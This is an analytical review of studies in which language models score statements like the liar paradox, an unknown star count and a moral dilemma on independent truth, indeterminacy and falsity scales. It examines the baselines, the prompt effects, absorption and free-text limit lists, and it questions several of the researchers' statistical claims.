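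Averaged over all five statements, independent scoring gave T = 0.379, I = 0.616 and F = 0.333. When the three scores had to total 1, the averages were 0.275, 0.534 and 0.191. Shrinking the independent scores proportionally to reach that total would have cut each by 25%, but uncertainty (I) fell by only 13%, while T fell by 28% and F by 43%.

### Did the fixed total suppress uncertainty?

To measure the effect of the constraint, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache subtract the forced average from the independent average and call the difference the strategy shift. For uncertainty, the shift was 0.383 on the star statement, 0.040 on John's height, 0.015 on lying, 0.005 on rain and −0.035 on the paradox. They conclude that forced allocation suppresses uncertainty "by up to 38 percentage points".

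This is correct for the stars, where I fell from 0.865 to 0.482. Elsewhere, the preprint describes this drop as "nearly 44 percentage points", but it is 38.3 percentage points, or 44% of 0.865. The journal version by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache doesn't contain that sentence. The other four statements show almost no effect, with an average I of 0.554 under independent scoring and 0.548 under forced allocation.

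Even a positive shift doesn't establish suppression, since a score can fall simply because the scale changed. The independent scores added up to 1.33 on average, so at least one had to fall when the total became 1. One way to allow for this is to divide each independent average by its total and compare the result with the forced average. For the stars, this gives 0.865 / 1.305 = 0.66.

| Statement | Independent I | Independent I, rescaled | Forced I | Forced minus rescaled |
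|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradox | 0.865 | 0.64 | 0.90 | +0.26 |
| Stars | 0.865 | 0.66 | 0.48 | −0.18 |
| John's height | 0.345 | 0.30 | 0.31 | about 0 |
| Lying | 0.530 | 0.33 | 0.52 | +0.19 |
| Rain | 0.475 | 0.39 | 0.47 | +0.08 |

Only the star statement's uncertainty score fell by more than rescaling alone would lower it. For the paradox, lying and rain statements, uncertainty made up a larger share of the total when the three scores had to add up to a fixed sum than when each was scored independently.

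The rescaled figures are ratios of averages, which can differ from the average of separately rescaled replies. For example, rescaling (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 1) separately gives I values of 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625. Dividing the average I by the average total instead gives 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5. An exact comparison would need the individual replies, which were released with the paper's code.

The largest gap in each direction remains however the scores were distributed across individual replies. A reply's rescaled uncertainty is I / (I + T + F). Because I can't exceed 1, this is at most 1 / (1 + T + F), which is at most 1 − (T + F)/3 when T + F is between 0 and 2. For the paradox, T + F averaged 0.49, so the average rescaled I was at most 0.84, below the forced 0.90. A similar argument shows that the star statement's average was at least 0.57, above the forced 0.48. For lying and rain,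 the replies varied little enough for the ratios to be good approximations.

The drop on the star statement can also be explained without lost information. A model in the role of a "probabilistic classifier" could treat the question as a coin toss and reply (0.5, 0, 0.5), or reply (0, 1, 0) because nobody knows the answer. If 52% of replies took the first form and 48% the second, the averages would be (0.26, 0.48, 0.26), close to the observed (0.231, 0.482, 0.287). Twenty replies near (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) would give similar averages.

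T rose from 0.160 to 0.231, which Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache interpret as pressure towards "confident assertions". But F was still slightly higher, at 0.29, and the two together made up only about half the total, so these scores are not a confident assertion either way.

The preprint also includes a corollary that treats any strategy shift, positive or negative, as "representational loss" under forced allocation. By that standard, the paradox lost information when its uncertainty rose. According to the corollary, the shift must be non-zero whenever the two sets of scores have different distributions. This is false, because scores that are all 0.5 have the same average as scores that are half 0s and half 1s. Any rewording that changed the averages would also count as a loss, even without a rule about totals.

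The balance between true and false barely depended on the prompt, so a reader who needs a single probability gets similar results from either one. Splitting I equally between true and false, after rescaling where necessary, gives the star statement a probability of 0.45 under independent scoring and 0.47 under forced allocation. The figures are 0.56 and 0.59 for rain, and 0.64 and 0.60 for John's height. None of the five pairs differs by more than 0.06. However, the equal split is an assumption that doesn't come from the models' output, and a probability of truth means little for the paradox.

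### What happened to falsity

Switching from independent scoring to forced allocation changed the falsity scores much more than the uncertainty scores. Falsity fell from 0.470 to 0.147 on the lying statement, from 0.370 to 0.100 on the paradox and from 0.305 to 0.175 on the rain statement, but it hardly changed on the statements about the stars and John's height. The lying statement and the paradox had the two highest falsity scores under independent scoring and the two lowest under forced allocation.

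This reversal fits the correlation between the two prompts' falsity scores, which was only 0.01, compared with 0.64 for their truth scores. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache found the low correlation striking and suggest that, under forced allocation, the constraint determines falsity more than the content of the statement does.

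The averages don't support that reading. All five statements had the same constraint, yet forced falsity ranged from 0.100 for the paradox to 0.287 for the stars. A fixed total determines the third number once the other two are known, but it doesn't determine which statement gets more falsity. The near-zero correlation shows that the two prompts order the statements differently. One plausible reason is that a statement that seems both true and false has no obvious place among "mutually exclusive categories", so the model puts it under "uncertain".

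The independent scores help to explain why most of the cut came from falsity. T and I together averaged 0.995, and the correlation between them was −0.82. So even when the prompt described all three scores as independent, the models behaved roughly as if truth and uncertainty had to add up to 1, with falsity added on top. Because changes in T and I largely cancel out, the total depends mainly on F, which explains the correlation of 0.89 between falsity and the total. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude from this correlation that falsity is the "dominant driver" of excess sums.

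The lying statement is the best evidence that forced allocation loses information. Its independent scores were 0.605 for truth and 0.470 for falsity, both substantial and fairly close. Under forced allocation they were 0.338 and 0.147, so truth went from 1.3 times falsity to 2.3 times, and rescaling the second pair cannot recover the first. It is also the only statement whose T and F alone added up to more than 1 on average, at 1.075, which is the stricter sign of conflict that Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez later adopted. The average sum of T and F was 0.80 for John's height, 0.76 for rain, 0.49 for the paradox and 0.44 for the stars, so the average total for those statements passed 1 only when uncertainty was included.

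It is less clear what the truth and falsity scores mean. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache read them as support for two propositions, that lying is right and that lying is wrong, but they asked only about a single sentence that says lying is right and wrong *at the same time*. A high truth score means that the model rates this description of a dilemma as true. A high falsity score means that it rates the description as false, which it might do if it treats lying to save a life as simply right. A model could also give 0.6 and 0.5 because the sentence resembles the instruction just before it, that a statement can be partly true and partly false simultaneously. Asking about "right" and "wrong" in separate prompts would show how strongly a model supports each.

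### How unusual is a total above 1?

When truth, uncertainty and falsity were scored independently, the three scores totaled more than 1 in 66 of 100 replies. Five sixths of all possible triples total more than 1, but Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache give this share as one half. They take the difference between one half and the observed rate as evidence of "a systematic preference for overdetermined epistemic states". One half would be right for two scores, because the pairs that total more than 1 fill half of a square.

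The observed 66% is therefore below the reference rate of 83%, and the conclusion reverses. The reported 95% confidence interval, from 56% to 75%, is also entirely below 83%. Models tend to write round numbers, but this makes little difference. If each score could only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, then 1,045 of the 1,331 possible triples (78.5%) would total more than 1. Three random scores would total 1.5 on average, and only the lying statement exceeded that. The journal version leaves out the comparison with random triples.

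Models aren't assumed to pick scores at random, so a rate below the reference rate doesn't show that they avoid totals above 1. The reference rate does show that a rate of 66% means little without a comparison. Forced allocation can't provide that comparison, because its prompt forbids totals above 1 and so its rate is 0%. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache acknowledge this when they call the contrast "structural rather than empirical".

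The rates for individual statements show something different from the average totals. The third column below gives the lowest possible average total for the replies that exceeded 1, given that all the others totalled 1 or less.

| Statement | Replies with an excess sum, out of 20 | Lowest possible average of those replies | Average total of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 19 | 1.64 | 1.605 |
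| Rain | 14 | 1.33 | 1.230 |
| John's height | 12 | 1.25 | 1.150 |
| Stars | 11 | 1.55 | 1.305 |
| Paradox | 10 | 1.71 | 1.355 |

The paradox had the fewest totals above 1 but the second-highest average total. Half of its replies totalled 1 or less, which includes the reply (0, 1, 0), and the other half totalled far more. In an earlier release of the study, GPT-4o gave exactly (0, 1, 0) to both the paradox and the star statement, according to Mason. Counting totals above 1 doesn't flag that reply, distinguish a total of 1.05 from a total of 2, or show which of the three scores was high. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache make the last point with the triples (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5), which both total 1.5.

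They had hypothesized that excess sums would occur specifically with paradox and moral conflict. They describe the results as consistent with that hypothesis, although the paradox had the lowest rate of excess sums among the five statements.

### What else differed between the prompts

The two prompts define uncertainty differently, in addition to using different roles and questions. The forced-allocation prompt defines it as a truth value that is "unknown or undetermined", while the independent-scoring prompt uses "unknown, undetermined, or inherently uncertain". The broader definition could raise I by itself.

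The independent-scoring prompt also encourages the result the researchers count. It says five times that the dimensions are independent or need not total 1, and it tells the model that a statement can be partly true, partly false and partly indeterminate at once. A model that follows these instructions closely will tend to spread its scores. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache accept that the totals reflect both the model's assessment and its compliance with the format, and say that only experiments with varied prompts could separate the two.

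*Is the Ladder Measurable?* (2026) reports a later experiment of this kind, in which deleting the sentence telling models that the scores need not sum to 1 left the pattern under study about the same, while deleting the neutrosophic framing removed it. This suggests that the framing mattered more than the permission. The comparison between forced allocation and independent scoring changes both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

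A cleaner test would keep the role, the question and the definitions identical and change only the sentence about the scores' total. Asking for each score in a separate conversation would also help, because the model couldn't adjust one number to fit the others.

### One hundred replies to five sentences

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache tested whether the rate of excess sums depends on the kind of statement. If it didn't, each statement would be expected to have about 13.2 excess sums in 20 replies. A chi-square test, which measures how far the actual counts are from the expected ones, gave a statistic of 11.32 with a p-value of 0.023. If the rates were equal, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

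The lying statement accounts for two thirds of the chi-square statistic of 11.32. Its odds of an excess sum were 19 to 1, compared with 47 to 33 for the other statements combined, an odds ratio of 13.3. Repeating the test on the other four statements gives a chi-square of 1.81 and a p-value of 0.61, so their rates of 50% to 70% are no real evidence that paradox, ignorance, vagueness and future events differ.

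These calculations assume that the replies are independent, but each set of 20 comes from only four models, each answering an identical prompt five times. If a model gave the same kind of reply all five times, those replies would contain no more information than one. If every model did this, the chi-square value would fall to 2.26 (p = 0.69), and the confidence interval for the overall rate would widen from 56–75% to about 44–83%. The temperature setting allowed some variation, so the correct figures lie between these and the original ones.

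The larger problem is that each category contains only one sentence, so the effect of the sentence can't be separated from the effect of the category. More repetitions would not fix this. The lying statement might have a high rate because it concerns morality, because it contains the words "right and wrong at the same time", or for some other reason peculiar to it. A significant chi-square result would show that these five sentences differ, but it would not support conclusions about moral conflict or paradox in general.

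The similarity between the four models also adds little support. Their average totals ranged only from 1.304 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 1.360 for GPT-4-turbo, which Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache take as a sign that excess sums don't depend on the particular model. But the individual scores differed more than the totals. GPT-4o gave an average of 0.720 to uncertainty and 0.260 to falsity, while GPT-4o-mini gave 0.540 and 0.436. All four models also came from OpenAI. Mason found excess sums in 84% of replies from other companies' models, so the effect is probably not peculiar to OpenAI, although that study also used only these five statements.

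The earlier release provides a rough check on stability. In December 2025, the same four models answered each statement once, and their scores summed to more than 1 in 7 of 20 replies, or 35%. In April the rate was 66%. For the rain statement, the average total rose from 1.000 to 1.230. The researchers hadn't published their December prompts, and in April they used whichever version of GPT-4o OpenAI supplied by default that day, so the change could come from the wording, the models or chance. If the listed dates are right, the journal accepted the article on 27 April 2026, three days before the researchers collected its final data.

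Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez took a more cautious view of their results in August 2026. They wrote that repeated answers to the same prompt are correlated, which makes their confidence intervals too narrow, and that readers should treat the results as "existence proofs". The data are strong enough for that, since a single valid reply with an excess sum proves that a model can produce one. They aren't strong enough to give a precise rate of excess sums for each model or kind of statement.

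### No plainly true or false statements

The experiment included no easy statements such as "2 + 2 = 4" or "2 + 2 = 5", so we can't tell whether a model gives excess sums only to difficult statements or to all statements. If a model replied (1, 0.2, 0.1) to "2 + 2 = 4", its scores would sum to more than 1 without any conflict or deep uncertainty. In their August article, Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez say that the excess sums appeared selectively on paradox and moral conflict and "essentially never on tautological controls", meaning statements that are true by logic or definition. The study they describe had no such controls, and its paradox had the lowest rate of excess sums.

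Without easy statements, the experiments also can't measure calibration. The researchers didn't compare the rain replies with the weather. Even if they had, the 20 forced replies would all have been forecasts for the same day. Their combined probability of rain was 0.59, with uncertainty split equally between true and false. The Brier penalty for that forecast is 0.17 if it rained and 0.35 if it didn't, but neither result would show whether it rains on 59% of the days when these models give that figure.

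So the experiment can't show whether independent scores are more or less accurate than forced ones. A model could give the same 0.865 uncertainty to statements it should be able to classify correctly, so the higher uncertainty on the star statement doesn't necessarily reflect what the model can classify. Checking this would require statements that the model can classify correctly, statements that it can't but researchers can verify, and statements that nobody can verify.

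### What the researchers claim

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache limit their main claim to "declared epistemic states", meaning what a model reports about a statement when the prompt offers it three separate scores. They say that an excess sum results partly from the options in the prompt and does not measure something inside the model. They also acknowledge that five statements are a small set, that repetitions are not independent examples, and that the rain statement refers to a particular date. The data support the limited claim, because the models used the freedom that separate scores gave them, and used it most on the moral statement.

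The preprint goes further in its discussion, saying that language models already "know" that moral dilemmas involve conflict, and that this conflict is lost because of the output format, not the models' internal representations. But the researchers compared only two sets of written scores and did not measure internal representations. A change of wording can alter what a model writes without uncovering a judgement that was already there.

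Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache also recommend that AI systems in fields such as medicine and law should not have to report their uncertainty as probabilities with a fixed total, and they propose independent scores instead. A doctor might well want to distinguish strong evidence on both sides from no evidence. But the study included no medical or legal cases, users or decisions, and they leave the link between excess sums and performance on real tasks to future work.

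## Repetitions with other models, more statements and changed instructions

The April experiment used four models, all from OpenAI, and only one sentence for each kind of difficulty, so its results might not hold for other models or sentences. Mason tested the same five sentences on models from five other companies. *Is the Ladder Measurable?* used 110 statements and tested which parts of the prompt produce the pattern of scores.

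### The same five sentences, five other companies

Mason tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Medium 3.1. Each model answered each sentence five times under each of the three prompts, at a temperature of 0.7, as in April. Of the 375 replies, 373 were readable.

Mason had only descriptions of the December 2025 prompts, wrote new prompts from them, and calls the study a parallel experiment. The prompts Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache used in April closely match Mason's, including the definition of uncertainty. The two sets of results therefore show how nine models respond to almost the same wording, but not whether different wording would give similar numbers.

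All 125 replies under forced allocation totalled exactly 1. Mason takes this as a sign that the new prompts are compatible with the original ones, but any model that follows instructions would pass the same check, whatever it believes about the statement. Both (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) sum to 1, for example. Mason doesn't report the three scores behind each total, so we can't tell whether forced allocation cut the uncertainty score for the statement about the stars by almost half, as it did with OpenAI's models.

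Under independent scoring, 104 of the 124 readable replies (84%) had an excess sum. The counts below were calculated from Mason's percentages. The last column shows the standard deviation of each model's totals divided by their average.

| Model | Replies with an excess sum | Average total | Relative spread of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 1.81 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 24 of 24 | 1.48 | 0.16 |
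| Qwen3-235B | 20 of 25 | 1.46 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19 of 25 | 1.35 | 0.23 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 16 of 25 | 1.31 | 0.28 |

The overall rate of excess sums is almost exactly the five sixths that random scores would produce, and the average total of 1.48 is close to the random average of 1.5. The rate is therefore no evidence that models in general prefer excess sums. The models were not answering at random, however, because every model's totals had a relative spread below the 0.33 expected from random scores. Individual models differed, with Claude's totals well above the random average and Mistral's below it.

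The gap between this rate and April's 66% is less certain than it would be if every reply were independent. If a model's repeated answers to the same sentence are counted as one answer, the 95% confidence intervals are about 65% to 94% for Mason's rate and 44% to 83% for April's, which overlap widely.

Smarandache and Leyva-Vazquez (2026), in *Type-k Neutrosophic Sets*, describe a further study of 1,830 replies from several companies' models. They report rates of excess sums from 62% for Mistral to 100% for Alibaba and Anthropic. Mason's rates were similar for Mistral and Anthropic but 20 percentage points lower for Alibaba.

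The lying sentence had the highest average total in Mason's data, 1.69, and every reply to it had an excess sum. The averages for the other statements were 1.53 for the stars, 1.48 for the paradox, 1.38 for John's height and 1.33 for rain. Mason concludes that moral conflict is the strongest driver of excess sums. Nine models from six companies now agree about this sentence, but adding models can't show how they would treat a moral conflict worded differently.

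Mason also tested three of the models on three plainly true statements, including "2 + 2 = 4", but only with a prompt that also required written explanations. Uncertainty averaged 0.03, compared with 0.74 for the five hard sentences with the same prompt. So the models don't give high uncertainty to every statement, a possibility the April experiment could not rule out.

### Three answers to the liar sentence

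The average for "This sentence is false" hides three very different replies, which most of the models repeated almost without variation.

| Reply (T, I, F) | Models | Total | T + F |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1, 0.5) | Claude, 5 of 5 replies | 2 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | DeepSeek, 5 of 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | Llama, 5 of 5; Mistral, 4 of 5 | 1 | 0 |

Qwen switched between Claude's answer and Llama's. Mason calls the three replies "philosophical positions", and a logician could defend each of them. If they are read this way, Claude's reply means that the sentence is half true, half false and completely indeterminate, DeepSeek's means that it is a balanced conflict, and the reply from Llama and Mistral means that it has no truth value.

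However, a model can give a stable reply without having a stable view of the paradox. A model that writes the same digits five times at a temperature of 0.7 probably gives them a very high token probability, but this could come from a general tendency to write certain numbers. For example, a model that defaulted to the midpoint of any scale it couldn't apply would also reply (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Mason did not reword the sentence or change the scale, which would have helped to distinguish a view about the paradox from such a tendency.

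T equals F in all three replies, so a reader who needs a single probability and splits I equally between them gets 0.5. None of the replies meets the stricter test for conflict, which requires T + F to be above 1, although the sum is exactly 1 in Claude's and DeepSeek's.

### Absorption

The reply (0, 1, 0) is a reasonable answer to the liar sentence. It is a problem when a model also gives it to statements that are uncertain for other reasons, which Mason calls absorption. If the liar sentence and the statements about the stars and the rain all get (0, 1, 0), a reader can't tell the paradox from the unknown count, or see that more evidence would help only with the rain.

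Dropping the rule about totals doesn't prevent this, because independent scoring allows totals above 1 but doesn't require them, and (0, 1, 0) is a valid reply under both prompts. The model could still have used the three numbers to separate the cases, for example by answering (0.3, 0.6, 0.7) for the rain. When it gives the same three numbers for different cases, they don't show why it was uncertain.

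Mistral is Mason's main example. Its most common reply was (0, 1, 0) for both the liar paradox and the stars, and its scores for rain were nearly the same. By Mason's counts, only nine of Mistral's 25 replies under independent scoring totalled 1 or less, and four of those were to the liar paradox, so at most five of its ten replies about the stars and rain can have been exactly (0, 1, 0).

Mason presents Llama as another case, but the evidence for it is even weaker. Only six of Llama's replies had scores that did not sum to more than 1, and five of those were its answers to the liar sentence. At most one of its 20 other replies could therefore have been (0, 1, 0), so under independent scoring Llama gave that answer mostly to the liar sentence.

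Absorption was clearer when the prompt also asked for written explanations. For each model, Mason added up the differences between its three average scores for the paradox and its three for the statement about stars. The total was 0 for Mistral, 0.03 for Claude, 0.04 for Llama, 0.34 for Qwen and 0.54 for DeepSeek. The largest possible total is 3, so three of the five models gave practically the same numbers to a sentence with no consistent truth value and to a claim about an unknown count.

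Mason argues that the model "has" the distinction internally and that three numbers can't express it. The argument relies on the explanations, which did differ between the sentences. The scores alone don't support it, because a model could give identical scores whether or not it represents the distinction.

In *Type-k Neutrosophic Sets*, Smarandache and Leyva-Vazquez propose to solve absorption by giving each of the three scores its own truth, indeterminacy and falsity scores, nine in all. A high uncertainty score would then have a low falsity score if it came from ignorance and a high one if it came from a built-in conflict. The experiment they present checked only whether models write scores outside the range from 0 to 1. It didn't test whether models would fill in the nine numbers differently for the paradox and the statement about the stars, and absorption could happen as easily with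 nine numbers as with three.

### From five sentences to 110

*Is the Ladder Measurable?* tests a more detailed scheme that Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez published in August 2026. It adds a fourth score, N for "neutrality", and sorts excess sums by which scores are needed to pass 1:

- **Strong:** T + F is above 1 without any help.
- **Weak:** T + F is at most 1, but adding either I or N takes the total above 1.
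- **Very weak:** only all four scores together exceed 1, as with 0.3 for each.

The August article treats the strong case as the sign of "genuine value conflict" and says that the weak case doesn't justify that conclusion. The article doesn't explain what N measures beyond calling it an additional degree distinguishable from the others, so *Is the Ladder Measurable?* tried three competing definitions.

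The study first collected 1,440 replies to eight statements, 180 for each. It then collected one reply for each combination of 110 statements, six model families and the three definitions, or 1,980 in total. All the main figures from the first run changed with the larger set of statements. The first run had given precise figures for its eight statements, but these were a poor guide to other statements of the same kind.

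T + F was above 1 in 22.3% of replies to ethical conflicts and 4.6% of other replies. The ethical statements were "unmarked", which apparently means that they did not make the conflict explicit, unlike the sentence about lying. The difference remained when the researchers resampled whole statements instead of single replies, to allow for similarity among the 18 replies to each statement. The rate was higher for ethical conflicts in all six model families. These results are much better evidence of a link with moral conflict than the result for the single sentence about lying.

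The link is still weak. More than three quarters of the replies to ethical conflicts did not have T + F above 1, so an alarm based on this measure would miss most of them. Both rates are far below the 50% that two random scores would give. The models usually kept T + F at or below 1, even though the prompt didn't require it.

The measure also failed to separate ethical conflicts from logical paradoxes. The ethical rate was 10.7 percentage points higher, which implies a rate of about 12% for paradoxes, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 6 points lower to 27 points higher, so the data are compatible with no difference or a large one. *Is the Ladder Measurable?* concludes that a high T + F marks "material sustaining both verdicts", whether or not values are involved. This claim is weaker than the August article's and fits the liar paradox better, since there are reasons to call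 the liar sentence true and reasons to call it false.

The conflict rate varied widely between statements of the same kind, with a standard deviation about as large as the average rate. For example, if half the statements in a set had a rate of 0% and half had a rate of 44%, the average would be 22% and the standard deviation 22 percentage points. A single statement from that set would show either no conflict or twice the average. The April experiment used one statement of each kind, so its results could be far from the average for that kind.

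The very weak case appeared in 13.9% of replies to statements about things nobody knows and in none to ethical conflicts. Here the models spread modest scores across all four options rather than giving high scores to both truth and falsity. So the scheme separates its two extremes, at least on average.

N added little to this sorting. Models gave N different values from I, so they did not treat the two as the same. Adding N to T + F took the total above 1 in 59.3% of the replies that could count as weak, but N changed the classification in only 0.4% of them. For example, a reply with T = 0.4, F = 0.3, I = 0.6 and N = 0.5 counts as weak with or without N, because T + F + I is already 1.3.

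### A crowded boundary

T + F equalled exactly 1 in a third of all replies. Models tend to write round numbers, and several ordinary answers add up to 1. For example, a model might give T = 1 and F = 0 for a plainly true statement, or 0.5 for each if the statement is as likely to be true as false.

This matters most for the anchors, the study's reference items. None of the 176 anchor replies had T + F above 1, but 137 (77.8%) had a total of exactly 1. The anchors look cleanly separated from ethical conflict under the current rule, which counts only totals above 1. If the rule counted totals of 1 or more, those 137 replies would all move into the strong category.

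The stricter rule makes more sense, because scores of 1 and 0 don't conflict. But a zero rate on the anchors doesn't mean that their scores were far from the limit. For many replies, an increase of 0.01 in either score would have changed the category, so the full distribution of T + F would be more useful for comparing kinds of statement than the share above 1.

### What the instructions contribute

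The scale in the prompt has a large effect on the scores. *Type-k Neutrosophic Sets* (Smarandache and Leyva-Vazquez) reports replies from six models under several prompts. When the prompt gave a scale from 0 to 1, none of the 990 replies contained a score outside that range. When it allowed scores from 0 to 2, 292 of 300 replies (97.3%) contained at least one score above 1.

They interpret the higher scores as states that the usual scale can't represent, but accept that this doesn't prove the models assess their own assessments. A simpler explanation is that the models stretched their answers to fit the new scale, which runs from 0 to 2 and has its midpoint at 1. A model that doubled its usual scores would go above 1 whenever any of them was above 0.5, and the average April reply included a score above 0.5 for every sentence except the one about rain.

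A third scale, from −1 to 2, permits every reply that the scale from 0 to 2 permits, yet only 305 of 889 replies (34.3%) had a score below 0 or above 1. The range of permitted replies alone can't explain a drop from 97% to 34%. The way the prompt presented the scale must have changed how the models interpreted the numbers. The book concludes that the results depend on the range and not on the wording, although the range is part of the prompt's wording.

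*Is the Ladder Measurable?* tests the instruction more directly. The pattern remained without the permission to exceed 1 but disappeared without the neutrosophic framing. The researchers conclude that the pattern is a property of models "answering this question" and not of the instruction inside the question.

The test rules out the simplest objection, that the one sentence permitting totals above 1 produces the result. The prompt as a whole could still produce it. A model trained on text about neutrosophic logic could infer from the name that such totals are acceptable, which would make the explicit permission redundant. The pattern disappears without the neutrosophic framing, which fits this explanation well.

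The framing can't explain everything, though, because T + F exceeded 1 almost five times as often on ethical conflicts as on other statements with the same framing. The most plausible reading is that the framing gives models a way of answering that they otherwise don't use, and a statement's content affects when they use it. If so, a figure such as 22.3% depends on both the prompt and the set of statements, and quoting it as the rate at which models detect moral conflict would be misleading. Comparing kinds of statement under one prompt is more informative.

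Later work by some of the same researchers is consistent with this. In *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026) traced most of an apparent mix of truth and falsity inside a small model to the sentence template. The choice of scoring model also matters. In a test described in the August article, three models scored the same set of responses, and the share with T + F above 1 varied about threefold between models.

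An experiment could separate the framing from the models' judgement by naming no logic and asking in everyday words how strong the case is for a statement and how strong it is against. If ethical conflicts still got two high scores, the neutrosophic vocabulary would not be necessary to produce them. The prompts, statements, raw replies and code for the 110-statement study are public, as are Mason's, so other groups could add this condition. Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez call for outside researchers to repeat the work and for checks against human judges, but no outside group appears to have published a repetition of the larger study.

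## Free-text reports compared with numbers

A model that gives (0, 1, 0) to both the liar sentence and the star statement might still describe the two differently in words. Mason tested this by asking for scores and a written list of limits together, and the lists shared few words even where the scores were identical. The models may have distinguished different kinds of uncertainty, or the words may differ only because one statement is about stars and the other is about itself. Later studies have compared models' words with something measurable, such as how much the models' answers vary.

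### Scores with a list of limits

The prompt was the independent-scoring prompt with an added requirement to list at least one limit of the evaluation, which Mason calls a "declared loss". For each limit, the model had to write what it could not evaluate, why this mattered, and how severe the effect was on a scale from 0 to 1. The same five models again answered each hard sentence five times.

Mason compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of words that two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both. A value of 1 means that the lists use the same words, and 0 means that they share none. For example, three of the limits that Mistral gave for the liar sentence and three that it gave for the stars contain 28 distinct words in total. Only "of" appears in both sets, so their similarity is 1/28, or about 0.04.

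Across all replies, the similarity between the liar and star lists was 0.056 for Llama, 0.066 for Mistral, 0.070 for Qwen, 0.083 for DeepSeek and 0.097 for Claude. It was low whether a model's scores separated the two statements, as DeepSeek's and Qwen's did, or barely separated them. Mason takes these low values as evidence that models make a distinction that their scores can't represent.

### The missing comparison

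A list of limits for the star statement will mention stars, counting and the universe, while a list for the liar sentence will mention sentences and self-reference. The two lists would share few words even if the model did not distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. Lists for two statements of the *same* kind would also share few words. Nobody can find out whether Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday, just as nobody can count the stars, but a list for the Caesar statement would mention childhood and missing records.

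The experiment needed several statements of each kind. If the lists for two unknowable facts overlapped much more than the lists for an unknowable fact and a paradox, that would be evidence that the words vary with the kind of uncertainty. If both overlaps were around 0.07, the measure would show only that the statements have different subjects. Mason displays a similarity of 1 for each statement with itself, but any list compared with itself would score 1.

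Mistral's results for all ten pairs of sentences give no sign that similar kinds of uncertainty lead to similar words. The similarities range from 0.061 to 0.143 and average 0.097. The star and rain statements are both ordinary factual claims for which the model lacks evidence, yet their similarity is only 0.084. The most similar pair is the statements about John's height and lying. Mason also found that none of the 324 different descriptions appeared under more than one sentence. The same objection applies to this finding, because a description that mentions stars is unlikely to appear in a reply about rain.

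Mason accepts that counting shared words is crude and suggests using sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Embeddings would recognize synonyms, but they would also separate texts about stars from texts about sentences because the subjects differ, so the same control would still be needed.

A control of this sort can overturn a result. Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues first found that, inside a small model, hedging words such as "maybe" were far more prominent for false beliefs than for plain facts. When they put true beliefs into the same sentence template, these words were just as prominent.

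### Severity and plainly true statements

The highest severity in each reply correlated with the reply's I score at 0.78. Mason takes this as evidence of a real assessment, because the prompt didn't tell models to make the two agree. But it did tell them to declare "why your indeterminacy value is what it is". The reply format also puts I before the list, so a model can choose severities to fit a number it has already written.

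Much of the correlation came from differences between sentences and between models. After Mason removed both, it fell to 0.29, which corresponds to about 8% of the remaining variation. The *average* severity in a reply had almost no relation to I (0.02) when Mason removed only the differences between sentences.

Severity also doesn't solve the problem of identical scores. Mistral gave nearly identical scores to the statements about the liar sentence, rain and the stars, and their average severities were also close, at 0.795, 0.779 and 0.760. Only John's height had a clearly different severity, 0.510, but its scores already differed from those of the other three.

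Another claim is that listing limits makes the I score steadier. For the stars, the score's variance was 0.0029 with the list and 0.1112 without it. But the second figure combines the three earlier prompts, one of which calculates I from a formula, so it includes differences between prompts as well as variation within each one.

The three plainly true statements are a better test of whether models adjust their lists to a statement's difficulty. They were "2 + 2 = 4", "All bachelors are unmarried" and "It is raining or it is not raining", and all three got very low I scores.

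| Average per reply | Five hard sentences | Three plainly true statements |
|---|---|---|
| I score | 0.739 | 0.031 |
| Highest severity | 0.740 | 0.101 |
| Number of limits listed | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Severity fell along with the I score, but because the prompt required at least one limit, the models still listed two on average, such as "language ambiguity", for statements that are true by logic or definition. A list of limits therefore doesn't by itself indicate uncertainty. The test also can't show whether models distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, because a model could pass it by reporting a single number that rose with difficulty.

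### What a plain request brings out

Mason next asked only for limitations, uncertainties or difficulties, without mentioning scores, severities or neutrosophic logic. Claude, DeepSeek and Llama responded to each hard sentence three times. Mason compared their answers with ten themes from the earlier lists, such as self-reference, temporal uncertainty and moral pluralism. All ten appeared in every model's answers in every repetition.

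So models don't need the neutrosophic vocabulary to produce these reasons, although they did need it to produce the high truth and falsity scores in the 110-statement study. Mason's further claim that the assessment "pre-exists" the prompt format doesn't follow, because the plain request also asks for limits. A model could write sensible commentary on request without having used any of it to choose its scores.

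The perfect result is also less impressive than it sounds. It would be hard to discuss whether it will rain tomorrow without mentioning time, or "This sentence is false" without mentioning self-reference. An encyclopedia article on the liar paradox would pass the same test. Mason doesn't say who or what assigned the themes, whether that person or program knew which prompt had produced each reply, or whether a second coder agreed.

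The way people code free-text replies can change a study's results. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two people rated how often language models hedge. Their first ratings agreed at only 0.498 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they reread the definitions and rated those replies again. Even coders who agree may both be misapplying the categories. The researchers later found that both raters had often marked requests for clarification as wrong answers, and they relabelled 247 replies.

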